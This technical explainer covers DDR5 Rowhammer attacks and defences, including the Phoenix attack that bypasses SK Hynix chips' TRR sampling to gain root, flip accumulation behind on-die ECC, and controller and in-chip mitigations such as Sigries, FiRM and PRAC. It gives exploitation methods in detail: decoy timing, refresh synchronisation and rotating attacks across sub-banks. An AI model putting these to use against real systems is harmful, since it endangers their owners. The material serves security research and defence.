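1. They chose a number of consecutive refresh intervals and assigned a leaky test row to each.
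2. In each interval they hammered both neighbours of its test row, then sent a refresh command.
3. Afterwards they checked which test rows still had their data. Ordinary refresh was very unlikely to have reached a test row at the right time, so an intact row meant that TRR had noticed the hammering in that interval.

They repeated this 25 times for each number of intervals. Existing fuzzers built patterns of at most 16 intervals, on the assumption that the sampler's behaviour would repeat within that time. There was no regularity at 32 or 64 intervals. A clear structure appeared once at 128 and twice at 256. The sampler on this module evidently repeated its behaviour every 128 refresh intervals, or half a millisecond.

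The first 64 intervals of the cycle showed no consistent pattern. In the other 64, the sampler repeated the same pattern every four intervals. It was almost inactive in the first two, more active in the third, and most active in the fourth. This pattern left 32 lightly sampled intervals per cycle.

The team then examined these intervals one activation at a time. Each interval had room for 59 activations, and each activation opened a row next to a different test row. Over 100 runs, the sampler almost always picked the last activation before the refresh command and ignored the other 58. An attacker could therefore hammer the aggressor rows for nearly all of a lightly sampled interval, as long as the last activation went to a decoy row.

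A second module used a different design, with a cycle of 2,608 intervals, or about 10 milliseconds. Its lightly sampled stretches were rarer, so the pattern that exploited them was longer.

### What happens when the program misses a refresh

On the test board, the researchers controlled every refresh command. A program on a normal computer has to infer the commands from access delays, and a single mistake makes it lose synchronization with them. The table shows one group of four intervals on the module with the shorter cycle.

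| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the chip samples | almost never | almost never | sometimes | most often |
| Program in step | aggressors | aggressors | decoys | decoys |
| Program one refresh behind | decoys | aggressors | aggressors | decoys |

Once the program falls behind, it hammers the aggressor rows in an interval that the chip monitors, and does so again in every later group.

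The program also has to stay in step for a long time. At 40 activations in each usable interval, and with only a quarter of the intervals usable, reaching the average of 103,300 for both aggressor rows together takes

103,300 ÷ 40 × 4 ≈ 10,330 refresh intervals

ZenHammer's method of detecting refreshes, the best available until then, went wrong about 0.129 percent of the time. The chance of getting through 10,330 intervals without an error is

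(1 − 0.00129)^10,330 ≈ 0.0000016

or roughly one in 600,000. Earlier attacks could tolerate such an error rate because their patterns were short and they resynchronised before each repetition.

The team first tried to detect refreshes more reliably by running three threads on separate processor cores, each monitoring a different bank. The hammering program accepted a refresh when two of the three threads detected it. This hardly improved the error rate, probably because interruptions by the operating system and accesses by other programs are hard to avoid.

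Phoenix uses self-correcting synchronisation, which keeps the program aligned with refreshes even though it misses some of them. If the gap between two detected refreshes is much longer than the usual 3.9 microseconds, the program has missed one in between, so it skips the corresponding part of the pattern to realign. In oscilloscope recordings covering about 25,000 refresh intervals at each of two hammering speeds, the program missed 9 refreshes at the lower speed and 58 at the higher one, and it detected and corrected every miss.

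### Results on 25 modules

The researchers had analysed only two modules, but the resulting patterns worked on every SK Hynix module they had. They tested ten server modules on the board and 15 desktop modules in a PC with the same type of processor as in the ZenHammer tests. The desktop modules were made between December 2021 and December 2024, and the ZenHammer fuzzer had flipped no bits on any of them. Each module was vulnerable to exactly one of the two patterns.

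| | 128-interval pattern | 2,608-interval pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop modules with flips | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Average flips in 256 megabytes of a desktop module | 13,050 | 4,989 |
| Server modules with flips | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average activations for a flip, by server module | 93,600–114,000 | 51,400–52,700 |
| Starting points that work | 2 of 128 (1.56%) | 92 of 2,608 (3.53%) |
| Chance of a good start with 16 copies | about 25% | about 56% |

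The activation counts in the fourth line are again totals for both aggressors. They show that the modules with the more sensitive cells had the longer sampling cycle. SK Hynix may have developed the stronger design for those chips, but ten modules is a small sample.

A program can't read the chip's refresh counter, so the attacker doesn't know which part of the cycle the chip is in when the attack begins. A single attempt would usually start at the wrong point. But the 128-interval pattern uses only a quarter of the intervals for its aggressor rows, which leaves room for three more copies aimed at other rows, each starting at a different point. Running four copies on each of four banks multiplies the chance that one starts at the right point by 16. The longer pattern allows the same improvement.

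The researchers then simulated three known attacks using the flips they had found. All 15 desktop modules had flips that could corrupt page tables, which Seaborn and Dullien attacked in 2015, and finding such a flip took 2 minutes 36 seconds on average. Eleven modules had flips that could corrupt a cryptographic key used for remote login, and five had flips that could defeat *sudo*'s password check.

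The researchers also carried out the page-table attack in full on a Linux PC with default settings. They used the newest of the 15 modules, for which the simulation had predicted the longest search for a usable flip, about 20 minutes. In ten successful runs, a program without special privileges took an average of 5 minutes 19 seconds to gain root access, which gives complete control of the system. The fastest run took 109 seconds and the slowest just over 17 minutes.

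According to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre published the record for Phoenix on 15 September 2025.

### How flips accumulate behind on-die ECC

The chips in these attacks had on-die ECC, but the ETH Zurich group told The Hacker News that it "does not stop Rowhammer". On-die ECC can correct one wrong bit in each block of data, but it does so when the processor reads the block and doesn't write the corrected value back to the cells.

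If hammering flips one bit in a block, a program that reads the block still receives the right data, but the cell keeps the wrong value. An ordinary refresh doesn't fix the error, because it recharges whatever value the cell holds. If the attacker then flips a second bit in the same block, perhaps several refresh windows later, the chip can correct only one of the two errors, and wrong data reaches the processor.

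Refresh therefore limits the time the attacker has to produce each flip, but it doesn't limit the time between the first flip and the second. The stored error remains until something writes to the block, such as a program saving new data. Scrubbing, in which the system scans the memory and writes corrected data back, would also remove the error, but it would have to reach the block before the second flip.

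The tests on the ten server modules fit this explanation. After one refresh window of hammering, 3.6 to 22.5 percent of the tested rows had visible flips, depending on the module. After two windows the range was 53.6 to 93.3 percent, and after five it was 93 to 100 percent. Jattke attributes the increase partly to accumulation and partly to timing, though the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Timing matters because a row is easiest to flip when hammering starts just after its ordinary refresh, and a longer attack is more likely to include a full window from that point.

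On-die ECC still makes an attack harder because it hides many single-bit flips. Whether a flip is visible also depends on the other data in the block, so a flip that the attacker finds with test data may not reappear with the target data. But manufacturers added on-die ECC to cope with occasional faulty cells. Google points out that current ECC schemes were not designed for security and can't reliably detect errors that an attacker causes.

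### Other memory makers, Intel processors and servers

All the modules in the Phoenix tests came from SK Hynix, and all the PC tests used AMD's Zen 4. This concerned some of the paper's reviewers. The researchers replied that covering several manufacturers was too much for one academic study, because Phoenix had taken two person-years. They expected analysing Samsung's or Micron's TRR to take about as long as SK Hynix's had. Google was continuing to investigate other hardware.

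Phoenix therefore doesn't show whether Samsung and Micron modules are safe, but there are some reasons to doubt that they are. Their cells flipped after 16,000 activations of each aggressor in the REFault tests, so these modules also depend on TRR designs that the manufacturers haven't disclosed. The one DDR5 module that ZenHammer defeated was apparently made by Samsung, though it was an early module whose TRR may have been weaker than that of later ones.

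An attacker would have to adapt the timing on Intel processors, because the controllers that Jattke and colleagues observed send refresh commands twice as often, in smaller batches. Raptor Lake's memory controller also has its own Rowhammer defence. Jattke wrote in his thesis that he knew of no attack that had defeated defences in both the processor and the memory at the same time.

Servers normally add error correction across all the chips of a module, on top of on-die ECC. Jattke lists the effect of this additional correction as a question for future research, and the experiments flipped bits in server modules on a test board, not in a working server. Tom's Hardware reported that neither kind of error correction helps against Phoenix, but the experiments support this only for on-die ECC.

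## Defences in the memory controller and Microsoft's Sigries

Phoenix worked because the samplers in DDR5 chips skipped most activations. The memory controller issues every activate command, so a defence in the controller can account for all of them. It can also protect memory that is already on sale. Taneja and Qureshi point out that large cloud companies have begun to reuse modules from retired servers, which could keep today's DDR5 chips in service for more than a decade.

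Well before Phoenix, *Stop! Hammer time*, a paper by Loughlin and three colleagues, criticised memory makers for disclosing little about their defences. Two of those colleagues, Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman, later helped develop Sigries, which Microsoft built into one of its own server processors.

### Refreshing neighbours that the controller can't identify

Once a controller has identified an aggressor row, it must refresh the neighbouring rows, but it has no information about the physical order of the rows. The neighbours of row 1,000 may not be rows 999 and 1,001, and refreshing the wrong rows would leave the victim rows unprotected.

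Many academic designs assumed that the controller could send a "nearby row refresh" command to a single bank. The memory standards never included one, as Taneja and Qureshi (2025), in *DREAM*, explain. DDR5 instead offers directed refresh management (DRFM), which works in two steps:

1. When the controller closes a suspicious row, it uses a special form of the precharge command, which makes the chip store the row's address.
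2. The controller then sends a DRFM command, and the chip refreshes the rows that are physically next to the stored one.

The controller only has to identify the aggressor row. However, every DRFM command blocks several banks. One version blocks eight banks for 240 nanoseconds, and the other blocks all 32 for 280. If only one of those banks has stored a row, the others are blocked unnecessarily. DREAM therefore delays the command until a bank needs to store a second row. By then the other banks have often stored rows too, and a single command handles them all.

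According to Intel's *Rowhammer*, the DDR5 standard doesn't allow a system to enable DRFM at the same time as PRAC, a defence that uses per-row counters inside the chip.

### PARA and the odds of escaping

The simplest way to choose rows for DRFM is at random. Kim, Daly and colleagues proposed random selection in 2014 under the name PARA. Each time a row is activated, the controller has its neighbours refreshed with a small probability *p*. PARA stores no history, so an attacker can't use decoys to push an aggressor row out of a table, and every activation of the aggressor has the same chance of triggering a refresh.

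For a double-sided threshold of 3,000, Taneja and Qureshi set *p* to 1/150. The chance that one aggressor row gets through 3,000 activations without being selected is

(1 − 1/150)^3,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^−9

or about two in a billion. In a double-sided attack, selecting either aggressor refreshes the victim between them, so both have to escape. The chance of that is the square of the first number, about 3.7 × 10^−18.

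The odds have to be this long because an attacker can keep trying. One bank has room for about 6 × 10^14 activations in a year. With one selection in every 150, the victim row is refreshed about four trillion times, and each refresh begins a new attempt:

4.1 × 10^12 × 3.7 × 10^−18 ≈ 0.000015 failures a year

That is one failure in about 66,000 years of continuous attack on the bank. Taneja and Qureshi aimed for one in 10,000 years, which is comparable to the rate at which banks fail naturally. A more exact calculation in their paper shows that a probability of 1/157.7 would have been enough, so sampling 5 percent more often than necessary makes failures more than six times rarer. Because the failure rate is this sensitive, failures would also become much more common if an attacker found a way to make some activations without any risk of selection.

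PARA's main drawback is that it refreshes neighbours even when nobody is attacking, which slowed ordinary programs by an average of 4.4 percent in Taneja and Qureshi's simulations. As thresholds fall, *p* has to rise for all programs. The underlying difficulty is that random sampling can miss even a heavily hammered row many times in succession, which Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the non-selection problem in *Loaded Dice*. A fixed-rate defence can make this less likely only by sampling more often.

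### Graphene and the Misra-Gries algorithm

Graphene, which Park, Kwon and colleagues published in 2020, counts activations and refreshes a row's neighbours only when its count approaches the threshold. It uses the Misra-Gries algorithm, a 1982 method for finding the most frequent items in a long sequence with a small table, so it doesn't need a counter for every row.

The table holds a few row addresses, each with a count. A separate spill counter covers the activations of rows that are not in the table. The rules are:

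- If the activated row is in the table, its count rises by one.
- If it isn't, and the spill counter equals the lowest count in the table, the new row replaces the row with that count, and the count rises by one.
- Otherwise, the spill counter rises by one.

With a table of two entries and the sequence A, B, C, A, D, A, B, A, C, this gives:

| Row activated | First entry | Second entry | Spill counter |
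|---|---|---|---|
| A | A: 1 | empty | 0 |
| B | A: 1 | B: 1 | 0 |
| C | A: 1 | B: 1 | 1 |
| A | A: 2 | B: 1 | 1 |
| D | A: 2 | D: 2 | 1 |
| A | A: 3 | D: 2 | 1 |
| B | A: 3 | D: 2 | 2 |
| A | A: 4 | D: 2 | 2 |
| C | A: 4 | C: 3 | 2 |

Row A stays in the table even though more than half of the activations go to other rows. The count for C is too high, because C has been activated only twice, but a count can never be too low. A row outside the table, such as B at the end, can't have had more activations than the spill counter's value.

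Manufacturer A's DDR4 table lacked this safeguard, so decoys could push the aggressor rows out of it. In Graphene, the spill counter still accounts for a displaced row's activations, and if the row returns, its count starts at least as high as when it was displaced.

The table's size follows from arithmetic. Each activation adds one to exactly one counter, and the spill counter never exceeds any count in the table. With three counters in total, the spill counter can be at most 3 after nine activations, so any row with more than three activations must be in the table. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) gives the general rule that a table with *N* entries must contain every row that received more than *W* ÷ (*N* + 1) of the last *W* activations.

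Graphene has to act at half the threshold because it clears the table once per refresh window. If the limit were 3,000, an attacker could activate a row 2,999 times just before the table is cleared and 2,999 times just after, without causing a refresh. With a limit of 1,500, the same trick yields at most 2,998 activations. Since 620,000 activations fit into a window, the table needs more than

620,000 ÷ 1,500 − 1 ≈ 412

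entries. Taneja and Qureshi, who allow for slightly more activations, arrive at 416 for each bank.

The 416 entries take up only 1,560 bytes, but the controller has to compare each activated row with all of them at once. That requires content-addressable memory, which is large and uses a lot of power, and a server processor may control hundreds of banks. Taneja and Qureshi regard this as the main reason no manufacturer has adopted the full design.

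### BlockHammer and slowing the attacker down

BlockHammer, which Yağlıkçı and colleagues proposed in 2021, delays activations of suspicious rows so that they can't reach the threshold before the victim's next ordinary refresh. Because BlockHammer doesn't need extra refreshes of victim rows, the controller doesn't need to know which rows are adjacent, and the memory doesn't need DRFM.

BlockHammer finds suspicious rows with an array of shared counters. Each row's address selects several counters, and each activation of the row raises them all. BlockHammer takes the lowest of them as its estimate of the row's activation count. Because other rows may raise the same counters, the estimate can be too high but not too low. BlockHammer runs two such arrays and clears them alternately, so that clearing one doesn't erase all the recent history.

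If the threshold is 3,000 and BlockHammer starts to intervene after 1,000 activations, an attacker can make the first 1,000 in 46 microseconds. The controller then has to spread the other 2,000 over the rest of the 32-millisecond window, at one every 16 microseconds, which is about 350 times slower than the memory allows. BlockHammer can also limit how many memory requests a program makes if it repeatedly activates suspicious rows.

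Ordinary programs should rarely be delayed. The busiest row in the 22 benchmark programs that Taneja and Qureshi measured received 312 activations in a window. But a harmless program whose row shares counters with an attacker's rows might wait 16 microseconds for a single access, hundreds of times longer than usual. A cloud provider can't easily accept that delay, since its customers share the same memory.

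### How Sigries combines counting and sampling

Microsoft designed its own memory controller for the Azure Cobalt 200, a 132-core processor for its cloud service, and could therefore add a Rowhammer defence. Saroiu, Yadalam and colleagues described this defence, Sigries, in *From Lab to Fleet*, a paper presented at a computer architecture conference in 2026. Taneja and Qureshi call it the first Rowhammer defence in production that a research paper describes in detail. By their account, Microsoft's engineers set six requirements:

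- very little slowdown when there is no attack
- no individual programs that slow down far more than the rest
- continued operation under attack, without delays on the scale of microseconds
- low hardware cost
- simple configuration for different hardware
- an adjustable limit on how long the system is exposed

PARA doesn't meet the first of these, and Graphene doesn't meet the fourth. Sigries uses a smaller version of Graphene's table for normal operation and switches to PARA when the table is too small:

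1. Sigries divides each bank into sub-banks and gives each one a Misra-Gries table with a few dozen entries.
2. As long as the spill counter stays below the limit, the table is certain to contain every row that has reached the limit. Sigries refreshes the neighbours of those rows and no others.
3. If the spill counter reaches the limit, a row outside the table may have reached it too. Sigries then switches that sub-bank to random sampling.
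4. Sampling continues for several minutes, or longer if additional counters indicate that the attack is still going on. After that, Sigries clears the table and goes back to counting.

Ordinary programs spread their accesses widely enough to keep the spill counter low, so they cause no extra refreshes. An attacker can easily force the switch by hammering more rows in one sub-bank than that sub-bank's table can hold.

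Microsoft did not publish the settings it uses in Cobalt 200. Taneja and Qureshi inferred them from the description in its paper:

| Setting | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Double-sided threshold | 3,000 | Microsoft's paper doesn't expect thresholds to fall below a few thousand |
| Table entries per sub-bank | 32 | Microsoft's paper mentions a few dozen |
| Sub-banks per bank | 8 | With 8 or more, the benchmark programs never forced a switch |
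| Limit for the table | 1,500 | Half the threshold, as in Graphene |
| Sampling probability | 1/150 | The usual value for a threshold of 3,000 |
| Shortest period of sampling | 8,760 windows, or 4.7 minutes | Microsoft's exposure target of one hour a year |

### Why both switches are unsafe

Counting and sampling are each safe on their own if a row starts with no activations since its neighbours were last refreshed. If a row already has some activations when Sigries switches between them, it has less margin before the threshold than either method is designed for.

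Microsoft's engineers had recognised that this problem arises when the defence switches from counting to sampling. A row may already have 1,500 activations when sampling begins, leaving PARA only half the usual number of activations in which to select it. They accepted this weakness for one refresh window and made such windows rare. If sampling lasts at least 8,760 windows, at most one window in 8,760 is vulnerable, equivalent to one hour in a year.

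Taneja and Qureshi show that Sigries's switch back to counting, which its designers considered always safe, can leave a row's neighbours unprotected. Suppose a row has been activated 2,500 times during sampling without being selected. PARA permits this, because 2,500 is below the threshold of 3,000. Sigries then clears the table and starts counting from zero, so the row can receive another 1,500 activations, for a total of 4,000, before its neighbours are refreshed.

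A row rarely escapes sampling 2,500 times, but with 1,500 activations guaranteed after the switch, each aggressor has to escape only 1,500 times instead of 3,000. The chance that both succeed is about two in a billion per attempt, which is small but roughly 500 million times higher than under continuous PARA. The much shorter time to failure that Taneja and Qureshi calculate comes from the other switch, which Microsoft already knew about.

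### Attacking thousands of sub-banks in turn

Microsoft's limit of one hour a year applies to each sub-bank separately, as its engineers confirmed to Taneja and Qureshi. But Cobalt 200 has 12 memory channels with 64 banks each, which makes 6,144 sub-banks if each bank has eight. An attacker can move on to a new sub-bank in every refresh window, forcing each one to switch to sampling. After 6,144 windows, the attacker waits 2,616 more for the first sub-bank to return to counting, and then starts again. One sub-bank or another is therefore vulnerable in

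6,144 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 70 percent

of all windows. The counters that should extend the sampling period don't help, because each sub-bank is under attack for a single window and then sees no further hammering for nearly five minutes.

In each attacked sub-bank, the attacker hammers 33 rows, one more than the table holds. The danger is greatest when Sigries clears the table partway through. Activations before that moment no longer count, and each row can then receive 1,500 more before the table overflows and sampling starts. The later the table is cleared, the fewer activations remain in which PARA can select the row before it reaches 3,000:

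| Activations of each row before the table is cleared | Activations left for sampling | Average number of selections | Chance that both aggressors escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1,425 | 9.5 | 5 in a billion |
| 825 | 675 | 4.5 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1,425 | 75 | 0.5 | 37% |

The chance averages 4.2 percent over all the possible moments, so the attacker needs about 24 vulnerable windows, or 34 windows altogether. At 32 milliseconds each, these take about one second. On the same processor, PARA alone would last about 13 years (10,000 years divided by 768) even with all 768 banks under continuous attack.

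The one-second figure is a rough estimate because it assumes that in every attacked window, Sigries clears the table before it overflows. Taneja and Qureshi's attack activates each row 4,000 times over 32 milliseconds, so the first 1,500 take 12 milliseconds. If Sigries clears the table at a random moment, it does so early enough in only three out of eight windows, which would lengthen the estimate to about three seconds. But an attacker who discovered when Sigries clears its tables could time the hammering to succeed in almost every vulnerable window.

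The assumed threshold matters far more. "Failure" here means that both aggressors reach 3,000 activations, while recent DDR5 chips need at least 5,000 before a bit flips. If Microsoft set Sigries for 3,000 and installed such chips, both aggressors would have to avoid being sampled for another 2,000 activations each. The chance of that is about two in a trillion, which would make the attack impractical. This margin would not exist if Microsoft chose its settings to match the real threshold of its memory. Outsiders can't tell which is the case without knowing the settings.

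Taneja and Qureshi did not attack a real Cobalt 200. An attacker would also have to get past the TRR in the memory chips, and a server with Sigries is no worse off than the many servers whose processors have no defence. The researchers told Microsoft's engineers about the unsafe switch on 8 July 2026 and sent them a draft on 3 August. They corrected their description of Sigries in response to the engineers' comments. But they later revised the calculation, and the published paper gives a shorter time to failure than the draft did. The paper doesn't report whether Microsoft accepts the result or plans to change its settings.

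### FiRM and a shared activation budget

Taneja and Qureshi propose a replacement called FiRM (Filtered Rowhammer Mitigation). It also ignores ordinary programs and starts refreshing neighbours only when traffic is suspicious, but its two modes share a single budget of 3,000 activations.

FiRM also replaces the searchable tables with plain counters. Each bank has 256, and each counter records the total activations of 512 rows. The controller can find the right counter directly from the row's address. The total is at least as high as the count for any single row, so no aggressor can go undetected. The total doesn't show which row is responsible, but FiRM uses it only to determine when to start the second stage.

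That stage begins when a counter passes 1,250. The controller doesn't know when the chip refreshes each row, so FiRM has to assume that an attacker makes 1,250 activations before the counter is cleared and 1,250 after. This leaves 500 of the 3,000. The first version, FiRM-P, uses PARA for the second stage and adjusts the probability to what is left of the budget:

| Phase | Sampling probability | Activations within which a row must be selected |
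|---|---|---|
| Rest of the current window and one more | 1/25 | 500 |
| Following 794 windows | 1/150 | 3,000 |
| Last window before counting resumes | 1/60 | 1,250 |

In each phase, the chance that a row escapes is about two in a billion or less, as with PARA at full strength. The higher rate in the last window makes the switch back safe. A row is very unlikely to escape for more than 1,250 activations before the switch and can receive at most 1,250 afterwards, so the total is very unlikely to exceed 2,500. Attacking sub-banks in turn gains nothing, because none of them has a weak window.

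The second version, FiRM-D, doesn't use random numbers. Each of its counters covers 16 rows from each of 32 banks. Once the counter passes 1,250, the controller sends a DRFM command after every 29 activations. The command covers one of the 16 rows in every bank, and the next command covers the next row. A row may have to wait for 16 such commands, and clearing the counter can cost almost one more interval of 29:

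2 × 1,250 + 17 × 29 = 2,993

The controller keeps track of which row is next when it clears the counter. Otherwise it might start again from the first row each time and never reach the last.

In simulations without an attack, neither version slowed any of the 22 benchmark programs. FiRM's counters averaged 474 activations per window, far below 1,250. Under attack, FiRM-P slows other programs about as much as Sigries does. FiRM-D can make them take twice as long, because it refreshes the neighbours of all the rows that share a counter and blocks all 32 banks each time.

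Sigries is more efficient than FiRM-P against simple attacks. If an attacker hammers ten rows in one sub-bank, Sigries can track all ten in its table and refresh their neighbours once per 1,500 activations, while FiRM-P samples one activation in 150. Taneja and Qureshi consider this advantage irrelevant because an attacker who knows the design, or a fuzzer that tries many patterns, would add rows until the table overflows.

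## Refresh management and per-row activation counting in DDR5

Defences inside the DRAM chip can use the manufacturer's knowledge of the chip, which defences in the memory controller lack, but they don't have enough time for mitigating refreshes. Two DDR5 features address this by having the controller set aside time for the chip to perform them. With refresh management (RFM), the controller gives a busy chip extra time at regular intervals. With per-row activation counting (PRAC), the chip requests time when a row's activation count gets too high.

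### How refresh management works

The controller keeps one activation count for each bank. When the count reaches a set limit, the controller sends a refresh management (RFM) command and stops accessing the bank while the chip refreshes likely victim rows. The command takes 350 nanoseconds when it covers all banks and 190 nanoseconds when it covers one bank in each bank group.

The RFM command doesn't name a row. If the limit is 32, the controller sends the same command whether a program has opened one row 32 times or 32 rows once each. RFM gives the chip more time for refreshes, but the chip still has to find the aggressor rows with its own tracker.

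The extra time helps very little if the tracker is weak. *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (Jaleel, Keckler and Saileshwar, 2024) simulated 500 attack patterns based on TRRespass and Blacksmith. Against a tracker like those in DDR4 chips, a row could reach 73,000 activations before the chip refreshed its neighbours with one mitigation per refresh interval, and 64,000 with eight.

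A modified tracker recorded only a random sample of activations and discarded random entries when its 16 places were full. With this tracker, a row could reach 2,100 activations at one mitigation per interval, but only 300 at eight. These are the highest counts among the patterns tested, not a proven maximum, but they show that RFM is useful only if the attacker can't control what the tracker records.

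### Mithril, PrIDE and MINT

Researchers have designed several trackers that use RFM and have a calculable limit. One of them, Mithril, puts a Misra-Gries table like Graphene's inside the memory chip. More frequent RFM commands allow a smaller table, but it is still large for a memory chip. In *Loaded Dice*, Woo and colleagues put its size at 1,082 entries per bank, about 3.7 kilobytes, for a double-sided threshold of 1,000. This assumes an RFM command after every 16 activations, the highest rate in the DDR5 standard.

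PrIDE and MINT need far less storage because they select rows at random. PrIDE puts the sampled rows into a short queue. MINT randomly chooses which activation to select before each interval begins, so if an attacker activates only one row throughout the interval, MINT is certain to select it. The attacker does better by activating many different rows once each.

Suppose the controller sends an RFM command after every 48 activations, and the attacker activates both neighbours of a victim row once in each interval. MINT misses both with a probability of 46/48. To reach a double-sided threshold of 1,000, they have to escape 1,000 times in succession:

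(46/48)^1,000 ≈ 3 × 10^−19

This is about a tenth of the probability that PARA allowed in the earlier example with a threshold of 3,000. MINT needs more frequent commands to keep the probability this low at smaller thresholds. Woo and colleagues calculate that it needs one every 24 activations at a threshold of 500 and one every 11 at 250. The rate needed at 250 is higher than the DDR5 standard allows, and the commands would take up about 40 percent of the memory's time even without an attack.

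### Why exact counts aren't enough

A chip that kept an exact activation count for every row could identify the rows being hammered, but it could still fail to refresh their neighbours in time. An attacker can hammer hundreds of rows equally, and the chip can protect the neighbours of only one row at a time. Each time it does so, the attacker drops that row and concentrates on the rest, so the row that the chip reaches last receives the most activations.

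In *MOAT*, Qureshi and Qazi (2024) calculated how many activations a row can receive when the chip has perfect counts but makes mitigating refreshes only during ordinary refresh commands. The last row to be mitigated can reach 638 activations if the chip deals with one aggressor row in every refresh interval, and 2,195 if it deals with one every four intervals, which they consider the normal rate. More RFM commands would lower these numbers, but the controller would have to send them all the time. PRAC therefore combines exact counts with a way for the chip to request extra time.

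### A counter in every row

JEDEC added PRAC to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. The idea came from Panopticon, a Microsoft proposal. Each row stores its activation count in a few extra cells on the same wordline as its data. Seven or eight bits are enough for the designs described below.

The chip can read or change this counter only while the row is open. When the controller sends a precharge command to close the row, the chip first has to read the counter, add one and write it back. Only then can it lower the wordline. This is why closing a row takes more than twice as long with PRAC. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* lists the timings for DDR5-4800 memory:

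| | Without PRAC | With PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time before closing a row | 32 ns | 16 ns |
| Time to close a row | 16 ns | 36 ns |
| Minimum time between two activations of a bank | 48 ns | 52 ns |

The controller can send the precharge command sooner, which makes up for most of the delay when it opens and closes rows as fast as possible. But a program that needs data from a closed row while another row is open has to wait 20 nanoseconds longer. Accessing a row that is already open takes no longer than before.

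Refreshing a row also counts as an activation. *PVAC* points out that the counters therefore rise by one every 32 milliseconds, even in an idle bank. They would reach a limit of 64 after about two seconds. The chip can't then reset an aggressor row's counter until it has refreshed the neighbours that the count protects.

PRAC is optional, and manufacturers can decide much of how it works. The standard doesn't specify how the chip finds the rows with the highest counts, how many of them it records, or whether it also protects the neighbours of some of them during ordinary refreshes.

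### Alert back-off step by step

The part of PRAC that gives the chip extra time is called alert back-off. It works as follows:

1. The controller closes a row, and the chip updates the row's counter. The new count reaches the limit.
2. The chip sends an alert signal to the controller.
3. The controller can continue normal traffic for up to 180 nanoseconds. This is long enough for three more activations of the same bank.
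4. The controller stops all traffic on the channel and sends one, two or four RFM commands, depending on a setting. Each takes 350 nanoseconds. During this time the chip can refresh two rows on each side of one aggressor row and reset the aggressor's counter.
5. Normal traffic resumes. The chip can't send another alert until the controller has made at least one, two or four activations, the same number as the RFM commands in step 4.

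The delay in step 3 gives the controller time to find out why the chip sent the signal, because the chip uses the same wire to report other problems, such as transmission errors. The minimum number of activations in step 5 prevents the chip from blocking the memory with one alert after another.

Both rules also let an attacker make more activations after a row has reached its limit. With one RFM command per alert, the attacker gets four activations for each row whose neighbours the chip refreshes and whose counter it resets. A defence must set its limit far enough below the Rowhammer threshold to allow for these extra activations.

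### How Panopticon failed

A chip can follow all these rules and still be insecure. Qureshi and Qazi showed this with Panopticon, the design that inspired PRAC. In the version they examined, a row enters an eight-entry queue every 128 times it is activated. The chip handles queued rows in order of arrival during ordinary refreshes, one every four refresh intervals. It sends an alert only if the queue overflows.

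The attacker activates eight rows 128 times each, so that they all enter the queue at about the same time. The last of them has to wait 32 refresh intervals for its turn. Meanwhile the attacker activates it another 32 times in each interval, which is slow enough to keep the queue from overflowing. By the time the chip refreshes its neighbours, the row has received

128 + 32 × 32 = 1,152 activations

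or nine times the intended limit. The queue stores addresses without counts, so the chip can't tell that the last row has become the most dangerous. Starting the counters at random values helped little. An attacker then had to guess which rows were close to entering the queue, but still succeeded after about 16 seconds on average.

Woo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QPRAC*, found that the 180 nanoseconds of normal traffic allowed after an alert weakened Panopticon further. If the queue is full, a row's activation count can pass a multiple of 128 during this time without the row entering the queue. The chip then ignores the row until its count reaches the next multiple, when the attacker can do this again. With a four-entry queue, one row could receive more than 100,000 activations in a refresh window. Panopticon was designed for an alert that stops traffic immediately, which the DDR5 standard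 doesn't provide.

Comparing the full count with the limit on every activation would prevent this trick, but a first-in, first-out queue would still be unsafe. The attacker can keep the queue full and use the three activations after each alert on a row outside the queue. In the QPRAC analysis, this row could reach at least 1,283 activations. A chip with no queue would have to search all its counters after every alert. At 52 nanoseconds per row, reading 131,072 rows takes 6.8 milliseconds, about a fifth of the refresh window.

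### Many rows near the limit at once

Even a chip that always repairs the row with the highest count needs a safety margin, because an attacker can bring many rows to just below the limit without causing an alert, then push them all over it in quick succession. Researchers call this the wave attack or the feinting attack, and they call the version for alert back-off the ratchet attack.

In the following example, the limit is 64, the chip repairs one row per alert, and the attacker has prepared four rows with 63 activations each. The chip repairs the row with the highest count, or the leftmost one in the table if there is a tie.

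| Event | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first alert | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Attacker activates A, chip sends an alert | 64 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Three activations before the RFM command | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Chip repairs A, attacker activates B, second alert | 0 | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| Three more activations | 0 | 66 | 65 | 65 |
| Chip repairs B, attacker activates C, third alert | 0 | 0 | 66 | 65 |
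| Three more activations | 0 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Chip repairs C, attacker activates D, fourth alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Three more activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

Row D reaches 71 activations before the chip refreshes its neighbours, compared with 67 if the attacker had used only row D. If the setting required four activations after each pause instead of one, and the chip still repaired only one row at a time, D could reach 79, according to a similar example by Qureshi and Qazi.

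With thousands of rows, the attacker works in rounds and activates every remaining row once per round. At one RFM command per alert, the chip repairs one row for every four activations, so three quarters of the rows are left after each round. An attacker who starts with 50,000 rows needs about 38 rounds to get down to the last one. That row can then receive about six more activations, four around the final alert and two from the chip's own refreshes of nearby rows. The total, 44, is the lowest threshold that Woo and colleagues calculate for this setting.

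| RFM commands per alert | Length of the pause | Activations from one alert to the next | Rows left after each round | Lowest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 ns | 4 | 3/4 | 44 |
| 2 | 700 ns | 5 | 3/5 | 29 |
| 4 | 1,400 ns | 7 | 3/7 | 22 |

More RFM commands make the pause longer, but they reduce the number of rows faster, which allows lower thresholds. The thresholds in the table require a limit of one, at which the chip requests a pause as soon as any row has been activated once. A practical limit has to be higher, which makes the attack harder to prepare because the attacker has to bring every row close to the limit within one refresh window. At a limit of 256, there is time to prepare only about 2,000 rows, and the last of them can exceed the limit by about 33.

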